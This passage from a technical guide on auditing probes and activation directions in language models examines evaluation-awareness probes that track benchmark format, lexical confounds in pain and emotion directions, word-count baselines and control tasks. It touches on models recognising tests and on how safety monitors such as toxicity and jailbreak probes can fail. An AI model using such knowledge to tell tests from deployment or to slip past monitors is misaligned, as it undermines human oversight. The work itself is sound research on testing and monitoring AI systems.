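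| Prompts | Intended label | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as "evaluation", and the figure hardly changed between layer 8 and layer 31. This is strong evidence that the probe detects format, because both groups of deployment prompts came from ShareGPT. DeepSeek also rewrote user requests in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, and the probe classified almost none of those as "evaluation", so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result.

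### What the second probe may have learned

Training on all four groups cut the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned to detect evaluation once format stopped predicting the label. But a prompt's source still predicted the label perfectly, because every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT request and no evaluation prompt did. A probe could get these results by detecting MuTual dialogue among the casual prompts and DeepSeek's writing among the benchmark-style ones.

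The MuTual lines make this explanation fairly likely. A MuTual item is a test because it asks the reader to reason about a dialogue, but the experiment used only the first turn. A line like "Did you book the table for Friday?" contains no sign that it comes from a test. A probe that classifies 100% of such lines as "evaluation" has more plausibly learned to recognize scripted dialogue. The lines are also shorter than the user requests, because the length matching covered only the benchmark questions and the requests. The test prompts were a random 20% of the same four groups, so they shared all these cues with the training prompts. Devbunova does describe the MuTual group as a proxy.

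The paper also reports that neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety test sets, as "evaluation". These are evaluation prompts outside the usual benchmark format, so a probe that had learned to recognise evaluation in any format should have flagged some of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may not recognise them as tests, but a probe that had learned to recognise its training sources would give the same result.

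*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave prompts from the same four groups to open models and asked them to judge whether each came from evaluation or deployment. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, which is chance level, down from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. Its answers did not separate the groups, although its activations had separated them almost perfectly. Either the activations contain information that the answers don't reflect, or the probe was separating something other than evaluation and deployment. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that sensibly judges a bare line of dialogue to be ordinary use is marked wrong under this labelling.

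Drawing all four cells from one pool of questions would remove the source cue but create a harder problem. If benchmark questions and users' questions look the same, something else in the prompt has to mark it as an evaluation, usually the wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt is framed as a user's request and the other as an evaluation, for example by mentioning a benchmark. The paper argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the prompts in each pair still differ in evaluation wording, so they can't separate recognition of a test from detection of words like "benchmark".

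Using many different framings reduces this problem. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, put identical tasks inside all 36 combinations, and built a direction from each. Two directions from the same combination, using separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two from different combinations had a cosine of only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, while 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, averaging over all 36 combinations divides each of them by six, and the common part rises to

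$$\frac{0.273}{0.273 + 0.399/6 + 0.315/6} \approx 0.70$$

of the total. More tasks inside the same framing would do almost nothing, as the cosine of 0.9995 shows. For the test, the auditor should hold out whole framings and at least one whole source.

### Leaving out the words, or keeping them

If the main cue is the concept's name, the test texts can leave it out. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) does this for eight emotions with a set of 480 short texts. In 192 of them, a situation evokes an emotion without the text using the emotion's name or any close synonym, and another 192 are neutral versions of the same scenes. In one pair, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent, and the two texts differ in length by one word. Another 48 texts evoke milder emotion. The last 48 are vivid descriptions with nothing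 at stake, such as a lathe cutting brass, which help identify probes that respond to vivid description instead of emotion.

Three existing tools served as a check. An emotion lexicon matched 6.0% of the words in the emotional texts and 7.1% in the neutral ones. A classifier based on a small language model gave the emotional texts a higher probability of being emotional than the neutral ones (0.44 against 0.24), but it identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, below the 14.3% expected from guessing among its seven categories. Its accuracy was 82.5% on 90 texts from another dataset that did contain emotion words.

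The evidence supports a narrower claim than Keeman's conclusion that the emotion lies in the situation and not in the vocabulary. A general sentiment lexicon distinguished the emotional texts from the neutral ones, helped by words such as "death", "died" and "wrong". The 5.2% figure mainly shows that this classifier depends on emotion words, since without them it mostly predicted "disgust". None of the three tools was trained on these texts, so none could learn vocabulary specific to them. Static word vectors succeed on other stories that never name the emotion. The set also covers only one of the two cases in which words and meaning conflict. An auditor would need to add texts with an emotion word but no emotion, such as "Tickets for *Furious 7* had sold out, so they went for pizza."

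The opposite approach keeps the words and changes the meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* takes its triplets of anchor, paraphrase and distractor from two datasets. In CounterFact, the distractor mostly swaps a named entity. In SugarCrepe++, it changes an object, an attribute or a relation in a description. Models trained to compare meanings were nearly perfect on CounterFact but struggled on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or a relation changed. A swapped name is a new word that a detector could use, so passing with easy distractors is weak evidence that the detector tracks meaning. The strictest distractor contains exactly the same words as the anchor, as in "The guard threatened the prisoner" and "The prisoner threatened the guard". This pair can test a readout of who is in danger, but not a readout of whether there is a threat, because both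 sentences describe one.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) came close to this design in *The Pain Axis*. They built a pain direction in each of 25 open models and found that its score rose when a user insulted the model. To test whether the insulting words caused the rise, they rewrote 60 conversations so that users aimed the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The score fell in 22 to 24 of the models, depending on the type of insult, but it stayed about halfway between its levels for the original insults and for neutral conversations. So the wording can't explain the whole rise, though it could explain the half that remained. It may explain more than half, because users who berate themselves also seem to be suffering, and the score is lower for suffering users in other conversations, so their suffering may have caused some of the drop.

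A writer can also create a conflict by redefining a word, as in "In this memo, 'safe' means about to explode." *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested such redefinitions in 11 model settings and found that the familiar meaning continued to bias the model's answers in all of them. This makes the items hard to score, because a danger readout that stays low after the redefinition may be detecting the word "safe", or it may correctly reflect that the model hasn't fully adopted the new meaning.

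Pairs that differ by a single word are more informative if they include several kinds of contrast. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 200 pairs of moral and immoral sentences, including pairs that describe the same action with a different motive or a different target. Probes trained on some kinds of contrast scored 0.85 on others, compared with 0.60 for a word-count classifier. This transfer is better evidence that a probe detects meaning than high accuracy within one kind of pair, because bad motives and vulnerable targets are mostly described with different words.

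### Translation and shared first tokens

Translation removes most of the shared tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from stories in four languages and tested them on the fifth, with a median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999 across three models. Associated vocabulary could still explain this result, because a model may give a word and its translation similar activations. For example, the pain direction of Tagliabue and colleagues raises the probability of "pijn", "douleur" and "Schmerz", the Dutch, French and German words for pain, but so would a detector for the word "pain" in any language. The stories in all five languages also came from the same instructions, so any writing habit that resulted from those instructions could appear in every language.

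Pairs of concepts that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", test whether a direction represents more than that token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* used prompts that describe each concept without naming it. A method succeeds on a pair only if each concept scores higher than the other on the prompt that describes it. A direction for the first token gives both concepts the same score, so it fails on all 37 pairs, while random guessing would succeed on about nine. The paper's method, which reads the model's activations after the model has processed the whole name, succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs in each of five models.

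Averaging the vectors for all of a concept's tokens succeeded on 7 pairs in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 26 for the full method. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaging succeeded on 18 and the full method on 22, so success in that model may require little more than the identity of the tokens after the first. The test rules out a readout that uses only the first token, but a readout could still pass by detecting later tokens such as "hole" and "coffee".

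### Choosing the negative texts

All these designs need texts without the concept, and the choice of those texts affects the direction as much as the positive examples do. To find the pain direction, for example, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences about five kinds of pain, along with five kinds of control sentences: fear, negative emotions such as anger, bad events in the world, bodily sensations without pain, and neutral statements. They subtracted the average of all the controls from the average of the pain sentences, then removed the main axes along which the controls varied.

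The resulting pain direction had an average cosine of 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction. These values depended on the sentences used for comparison, so they don't by themselves show that the models represent pain separately from fear. The cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77 when the researchers built all the directions against neutral sentences, and were 0.08 and 0.14 when they built them all against the pooled controls.

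A small example shows how subtraction alone can do this. Suppose that neutral sentences have the activation 0, that unpleasant sentences share a component $u$, and that each group except the neutral one has a component of its own. Pain is $u + p$, fear is $u + f$, negative emotion is $u + e$, bad events are $u + w$, and bodily sensation is $b$. All the components are perpendicular and have length 1. Against neutral sentences, the pain direction is $u + p$ and the fear direction is $u + f$, so their cosine is 0.5. The average of the five controls is $(3u + f + e + w + b)/5$, and subtracting it from pain gives

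$$p + 0.4u - 0.2(f + e + w + b)$$

The cosine of this direction with $u + f$ is 0.12. The activations are the same in both cases, but pooling the controls removes more than half of the unpleasantness component from the pain direction and adds a negative fear component.

The paper explains its own low cosines this way, and Barenholtz found that averaged static word vectors show the same pattern under all three constructions. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore poor evidence that a model represents pain and fear separately. The comparison requires the same baseline for both directions and is worth reporting for more than one baseline.

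Pooled controls can still be the right choice for a detector. If a pain monitor shouldn't respond to fear, its negative texts should include some about fear. If the negatives were all neutral sentences, the direction would also capture general unpleasantness, and testing AUROC against more neutral sentences wouldn't reveal the problem. The most useful negatives share vocabulary with the positive texts. Tagliabue and colleagues added descriptions of injuries that explicitly cause no pain. On a standardised scale, pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 and painless injuries about −0.4 to 0.3. In every model, the painless injuries still scored above all other controls, so mentioning an injury raises the score a little even without pain.

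The choice of negative texts matters just as much when they describe an opposite. Contrasting honesty with lying may give a different direction from contrasting it with tactful silence. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat a direction as representing the pair of opposites rather than the concept alone.

### Checking generated texts for new word cues

Researchers often have a language model write the texts because it is cheap. Scherbakov and colleagues generated about two million stories for roughly $500. But the generated texts may contain patterns that correlate with the label, such as "suddenly" at the start of every dangerous scene. These add new cues while the auditor is removing old ones.

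A text search catches the simplest leaks. *AutoLexSteer* removes the target word and other words with the same stem from its generated word lists. It also rejects contrasts between near-synonyms, which leave too little difference to learn from, and clues so generic that they fit any subject. *AIPsy-Affect* also bans phrases such as "lost his temper".

The auditor can find cues that nobody thought of by training a word-count classifier on the new texts. All versions of a scene should be in the same fold, so that details of the scene can't leak from the training data to the test data. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels also helps, because a small set with many different words can produce a high score by luck. In Noël's check of the evaluation prompts, shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.515, with a standard deviation of 0.046, so the score of 0.993 with the real labels was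 not luck.

A crossed set allows a more specific check. The auditor deletes the listed cues from the classifier's vocabulary, trains it on the cells where word and concept agree, and tests it on the conflict cells. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that other words still predict the label. Some of them, such as "poison", will belong to the concept, since it's hard to write about danger without mentioning something dangerous. A word like "suddenly" is more likely an accident of how the generator writes. The auditor rewrites the texts to balance the accidental words and runs the check again on fresh texts.

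When Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from stories written by one model and tested them on stories written by another, the median AUROC was 0.993 to 0.998. So the directions don't depend much on how one model writes, although both models were given the same instructions and may write alike in some ways.

Somebody also has to read a sample of the texts to check that each one keeps its intended meaning and to notice cues that aren't words. In Devbunova's experiment, some of the rewritten user requests at first contained answers that DeepSeek had filled in. The usual probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation" with those answers present and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them, so the accidental cue had been hiding part of the format effect.

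## Comparing the readout with baselines that see only the words

The word-count classifier used to find leftover cues in a test set also gives a baseline score for the readout. If the classifier distinguishes deceptive texts from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.93, a readout that reaches 0.95 on the same texts is weak evidence that the model represents deception. There are several such baselines, and how good a readout looks can depend on which one it is compared with.

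### The baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest

The simplest baseline counts words from a fixed list, such as "hurt", "ache" and "burn" for pain. It misses every sentence about pain that uses none of the listed words.

A weighted word count learns its own list. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, gives word $j$ in a text the value

$$\text{tf}_j \times \log\frac{N}{n_j}$$

where $\text{tf}_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $n_j$ is the number of texts that contain the word. Words like "the", which occur almost everywhere, count for almost nothing. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The recipe in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts single words and adjacent pairs, and ignores those that occur in only one text or in more than 95% of texts. It also fits a second classifier on surface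 features alone, such as question length, digits and commas. A probe then counts as evidence only by its margin over the strongest baseline.

It's hard to guess which baseline will be strongest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained text classifiers on *XSTest*, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. Prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.508 and single words gave 0.679. Sequences of three to five characters gave 0.728, perhaps because related words like "kill" and "killing" share some of them.

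Unlike word counts, averaged static embeddings let a classifier generalize to words that were missing from its training texts, because words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. For example, a classifier trained on the averaged embeddings of texts with "coffin" will also respond to "casket".

Sentence embeddings come from a separate neural network, trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. That network processes words in context, so this baseline uses more than the words themselves. If it matches the readout, the test may well measure meaning, but passing the test doesn't require anything specific to the audited model. Sentence embeddings also don't always outperform baselines that use only the words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) classified educational questions by the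 kind of thinking they call for, and sentence embeddings were right 62% of the time, compared with 73% for TF-IDF.

The closest baseline uses the audited model's own input embeddings, averaged over the text. They cover the same tokens as the activations, have the same number of dimensions, and come from the same training. They lack only the processing in the layers, so the layers must account for any gap between the baseline and the readout. Averaging matters even when the readout uses only the last token, because attention can bring information about earlier words to that position, and the last token's embedding alone would be too easy to beat.

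Any baseline should use the same training texts, test texts and decoder as the readout. If the readout is a difference in means, the baseline should be one too. The readout also gets an unfair advantage if the auditor chooses its layer by test score. If 32 layers were equally good and their measured AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring layer would look about 0.04 better than it is. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar errors. The auditor can avoid it by choosing the layer on training data.

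### How much static embeddings recover

Barenholtz reran four published analyses with averaged static embeddings in place of activations, keeping the original type of decoder. The targets for place and time are numbers, so the measure is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. $R^2$ is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Target | Measure | Static embeddings | Language models |
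|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, main sentences | AUROC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain, more templated sentences | AUROC | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Twelve emotions in stories | AUROC | 0.84–0.88 | no scores on the same stories |
| Latitude and longitude of places | $R^2$ | 0.50–0.59 | 0.87 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Year of death of historical figures | $R^2$ | 0.42–0.57 | 0.78 (Llama-2-7B) |

The conclusion about the pain direction depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. An independent review found that simple lexical baselines reached at most 0.73 on the main sentences and 0.67 on the templated ones, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. But static embeddings close about half the gap between those baselines and the models, so the review's conclusion holds for keywords but not for vocabulary in general.

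Static embeddings also gave low scores to injuries described as painless, between −0.67 and −0.07 on a scale where pain sentences average about 0.7. Passing this check seems to require more than vocabulary, but static embeddings passed it too, so the similar result that Tagliabue and colleagues found in language models is weaker evidence of meaning than it seems. The static direction did much worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the directions from all 25 language models separated the two. An auditor would learn more from that comparison than from the main test.

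### Why banning the emotion word leaves its vocabulary

Sofroniew and colleagues told the model that wrote their emotion stories never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Those stories are unpublished, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from a replication, which another model had written from the same prompt, and held out a quarter of the topics for testing. Static embeddings identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of the test stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion.

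The ban sets the frequency gap to zero for one word and leaves it in place for all the others. In the original paper's example for "desperate", a man faces arrest, has lost his job, and his wife has left him. Telling this story without the word "desperate" still requires many words that often occur near it.

Barenholtz confirmed this with two tests. In the first, Barenholtz built each direction from the static vector for the emotion's name alone, without any stories. These directions still reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A story that never mentions grief can score high along the vector for "grief", because words like "funeral" have similar vectors. The second test used Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Static embeddings reached 0.79 to 0.82 on all the comments, and 0.78 to 0.81 after Barenholtz removed every comment that contained any of 244 emotion words. So most of the signal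 comes from the surrounding vocabulary. But the comparison doesn't include Claude's activations for the same stories, so it can't show how much they would add.

### What Llama-2 adds for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's place and time data contain 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, each represented only by a name. Averaged word vectors can predict longitude partly because eastern place names lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", while western ones lie closer to the names of American universities.

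Llama-2-7B does much better, and most of its lead comes from its layers. Its averaged input embeddings reach an $R^2$ of only 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as static embeddings. For year of death, the last token's embedding alone reaches 0.31. Compressing the activations to 300 numbers, the size of a static vector, lowers $R^2$ by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the lead isn't due to the greater number of dimensions.

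But most of the lead comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average latitude of each place's country would give an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with true latitude at 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe, one of the static embeddings. Barenholtz argues that richer word associations would improve this coarse sorting, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

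Vectors trained on Wikipedia, with one fixed vector per article, support that argument. They reach 0.79 on both coordinates and 0.80 on year of death, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same items. They have an advantage because each vector is already tied to the right person or place, while Llama-2 must infer who or what a name refers to. The test data also came from Wikipedia. The result shows that associations can produce such scores, but not that Llama-2 gets its scores this way. Llama-2's median error is also much smaller, at 760 km compared with 2,450 km.

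Random splits make all these methods look better than they are, because the training data include other places from the same countries. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, every method did worse than guessing the average location.

### Removing the part that static vectors predict

Two methods can get similar scores from different information. To see how much information they share, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the static vectors. Let $S$ contain the static vectors and $A$ the activations for the same items. A regression on the training items finds the matrix $B$ that brings $SB$ closest to $A$, and subtraction leaves a residual:

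$$E = A - SB$$

A new probe then uses only $E$. In Llama-2, the subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for the coordinates and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for year of death. The scores changed little in two controls, one that removed the same amount of variance along random directions and one that repeated the procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong item. The drop therefore depends on what the static vectors contain.

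The drop may look like proof that the model's map consists mostly of word associations, but any good map would lose about as much. With ordinary least squares, the residual is uncorrelated with the static vectors, so their contributions add up:

$$R^2_{S \text{ and } A} = R^2_S + R^2_E$$

Giving the probe the static vectors as well as the activations raised $R^2$ by at most 0.01, so with both inputs it is about 0.88 for the coordinates. GloVe and Word2Vec, another static embedding, scored 0.47 to 0.57 on the same items. Subtracting those scores from 0.88 means the residual should score 0.31 to 0.41, close to what Barenholtz found. For year of death, the same subtraction gives 0.28 to 0.36. Even a model with a perfect map of the world would fall from 1 to about 0.5 on this test. The test therefore confirms that the static vectors and the activations share information about location, but not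 that the model got its information from word associations.

In a second, more informative version of the test, Barenholtz first removed everything predictable from a place's country, which lowered $R^2$ to 0.01 or less. A new probe could still order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the static vectors contained beyond country reduced the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Static word vectors therefore don't explain most of Llama-2's ordering within countries, at least not linearly, although richer associations might.

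### Queries with misleading wording

Activations have also beaten word baselines on data designed to mislead those baselines. *Structured but Silent* uses three labels for each query, which record whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. GPT-5 wrote queries whose wording suggests a wrong label. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended labels, and 220 queries passed the checks. One query gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests that the query needs a live inventory lookup, but the query already contains the answer.

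Llama 3.1 8B was typical of the four models in the study, whose probes got all three labels right on 58–62% of these queries. Word counts, character sequences and sentence embeddings, all trained on the same 1,600 queries as the probes, managed 36–39%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show where its lead comes from:

| Label that the wording gets wrong | Queries | Best text baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
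| Needs outside information | 77 | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Needs processing | 70 | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Asks for a change in the world | 73 | 79.5% | 97.3% |

If the errors are independent, the lead of 18 points on the last label is more than three standard errors, while the other two leads are about one to one and a half. But the last label is the one closest to the wording, because the rule labels a query by its explicit verbs. "Find a hotel" doesn't count as a change, even if the user obviously means to book one. Predicting this label requires identifying the verb that expresses the request, which takes more than counting words, but it doesn't require inferring what the user wants.

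### Question types and toxicity

Raimondi and Gabbrielli's comparison is less convincing. Their 1,128 questions belong to the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies educational tasks from remembering to creating. Probes on activations reached about 90% accuracy, 17 points above TF-IDF. But each level has typical verbs, such as "list" for remembering and "justify" for evaluating. With fewer than a thousand training questions, a TF-IDF classifier has little chance to learn that "contrast" is similar to "compare", whereas a language model's embeddings already contain that similarity. Part of the gap may therefore come from better information about words. The probe for Qwen3-4B passed 90% after only 2 of 36 layers, which fits this explanation. A baseline using averaged input embeddings would test it directly, but the paper didn't include one.

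Raimondi and Gabbrielli also report that the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the text baselines' errors were more scattered. They take this as a sign that the model represents the order of the levels. But neighbouring levels also have similar verbs, so a detector for verb meanings could make the same mistakes. The main exception was that the probes confused applying with creating, which are far apart in the taxonomy. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute this to the imperative wording that both kinds of question share, so the probes probably respond to wording.

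*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) varies both the method and the test set for toxicity. One version of the test set leaves out every text that contains any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF. Another matches the vocabulary of the positive and negative texts. The table gives the AUROC for toxicity and for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

| Concept and method | Ordinary test | Top 50 words left out | Vocabulary matched |
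|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity, probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking, TF-IDF | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking, probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |

The toxicity probe kept more of its accuracy than TF-IDF when vocabulary no longer helped. For jailbreaking, TF-IDF did better on both tests. The jailbreaking entry in the middle column is undefined because every jailbreaking example contained at least one of the 50 words, which left no positive texts. Such data can't be used to show that a readout detects more than vocabulary.

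The comparison is uneven in two ways. The probe is at a disadvantage because TF-IDF learned from all the labelled training texts, whereas Lee and Kondor transferred the probe from a larger model without any labels for the new model. Even in its original model, though, the jailbreaking probe did no better than TF-IDF, reaching 0.974. In the middle column, TF-IDF is at a disadvantage because Lee and Kondor chose which texts to leave out according to the words it relied on. The matched vocabulary is a fairer test.

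Training data can also put a baseline at a disadvantage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. On data from outside the training set, a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same synthetic texts did much worse than the probe. But the researchers had already used a word-count classifier to remove training texts dominated by words such as "trivial". This filtering was a sensible way to improve the probe, but it also removed the cues that a word baseline would normally learn. Training the baseline on the unfiltered texts as well would show how much the filtering affected the baseline's performance.

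### What a gap or a tie can establish

A readout can beat a word-only baseline and still rely heavily on words, as the earlier danger example shows. There, a detector for "warning" has an AUROC of 0.85, and the direction $(1, 1.4)$ reaches 0.98. The word adds nearly three times as much to that direction's score as danger does, but the direction still beats the detector because it also contains some information about danger.

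A tie doesn't establish that the readout relies on words either. When "warning" and danger always coincide, the word detector and the correct direction $(1, 0)$ both get a perfect AUROC if there is no noise. The auditor needs texts where the word and danger don't always coincide to judge the readout.

The size of a gap is also hard to compare across tests, because AUROC is compressed near 1. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

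$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Lee and Kondor's toxicity test, matching the vocabulary triples the probe's lead in AUROC, from 0.05 to 0.15. In terms of $d$, the lead grows only from 0.50 to 0.71.

Percentages have a similar problem. In *Structured but Silent*, the odds of getting all three labels right for Llama 3.1 8B are 2.6 times as high for the probe as for the best baseline on ordinary queries, and 2.4 times as high on misleading ones. The probe's lead in percentage points grew on misleading queries, but its relative advantage did not, so the useful finding is that it still outperformed the best baseline there.

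A probe's lead over text classifiers on one data set may also be much smaller on another. The probes that Tsatsos trained on *XSTest* beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on that data set. On prompts from OR-Bench, which has both toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests as unsafe. They had learned something beyond the words in *XSTest*, but part of it was how harmful a request sounds.

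### Where a gap would be informative

The gap between the readout and the word baseline is most informative on the conflict cells of a crossed set, where the word and the concept disagree, after both classifiers have learned from texts where the word and the concept agree. The word baseline should score below 0.5 on these cells, and a readout that tracks the concept should score well above 0.5. Beating the baseline is not enough, because a readout that scores 0.45 against a baseline of 0.2 still ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

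Reordered pairs, like the two sentences about the guard and the prisoner, have the same word counts and averaged embeddings, so baselines that use only those can't do better than 0.5. A readout for whether the prisoner is in danger might still succeed by detecting which person comes first, so the set also needs passive versions, such as "The prisoner was threatened by the guard". All the sentences should end with the same phrase, because otherwise a last-token readout could use the final word. The comparison should also include a baseline that counts adjacent word pairs, because "prisoner was" appears only when the prisoner is in danger.

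Even the strongest static baseline gives only a lower bound on what word associations can do, because a language model can learn which associations go with each sense of a word. Barenholtz therefore recommends tests in which the words and the property suggest different answers, such as graded scenarios like the painkiller template. Averaged word vectors carry very little information about the property there, so vocabulary can't easily explain a readout that passes both that template and a companion in which a larger number is good news.

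## Control tasks and conditional probes

A probe trained on activations may succeed by memorising which label each word usually takes. Researchers use control tasks to detect this, and often cite a good result as evidence that a probe has found something real in the model. For a difference-in-means direction, a good result is weak evidence, because a direction that detects a single word can also get one.

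### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads the activation at each word and labels the word as a singular noun, an adjective and so on. They used 45 tags and activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. "Table" might get "adverb".
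2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that never appeared in training.

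| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, with activations compressed to 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All five probes are about equally good at the real task, but the larger ones can memorise nearly the whole vocabulary. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

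The probes also made different mistakes. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the hidden-layer probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself.

### Whether memorising should count against a probe

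Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned why probes should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language includes having memorised many words and selecting for high selectivity favours probes that memorise badly. They also found the control task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. They argued that the most accurate probe is always the best choice for estimating how much information the activations contain about a property, because a weaker probe underestimates that amount.

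Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task is valid in information theory too. They also showed that control tasks and the alternative proposed by Pimentel and colleagues have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms. In their experiments, the two criteria led to largely the same choice of probes.

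Whether an auditor should accept a probe that relies on memorised words depends on the probe's purpose. Memorised words are legitimate information about the texts at hand, but they are a liability in a monitor that will be used on new texts with new words. Measuring information alone is also too lenient a test. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence itself. The model's processing can still change how easy that information is to extract.

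One way to evaluate a probe is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes many bits to describe, so this score penalises memorising without a separate control task. Voita and Titov (2020) report in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that the method needs no tuning for selectivity, even with the two-layer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

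Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a short prefix of vectors, trained so that the language model GPT-2 would output a word's tag as its next token. When they gave GPT-2 random weights, the method tagged only 13.1% of words correctly, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag. On a control task, which a method that learns so little by itself should fail, it scored 7.7% with random weights but 74.5% with the trained GPT-2.

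GPT-2's training had therefore made the words easier to recognise, and the prefix could use that. So control accuracy measures how easily a given method can read word identity from a given set of activations. Hewitt and Liang had already used it this way to compare layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but with lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that the first layer's advantage came from word identity, which is easier to read close to the input.

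Selectivity can even be negative for a property that the activations contain. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity throughout the training of two small Pythia models, both for the distance between a word and the word it depends on grammatically and for the word's depth in the sentence's structure. Labels assigned to each word at random were easier to predict than either property. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests the models were learning something about both properties.

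### Why a difference in means passes

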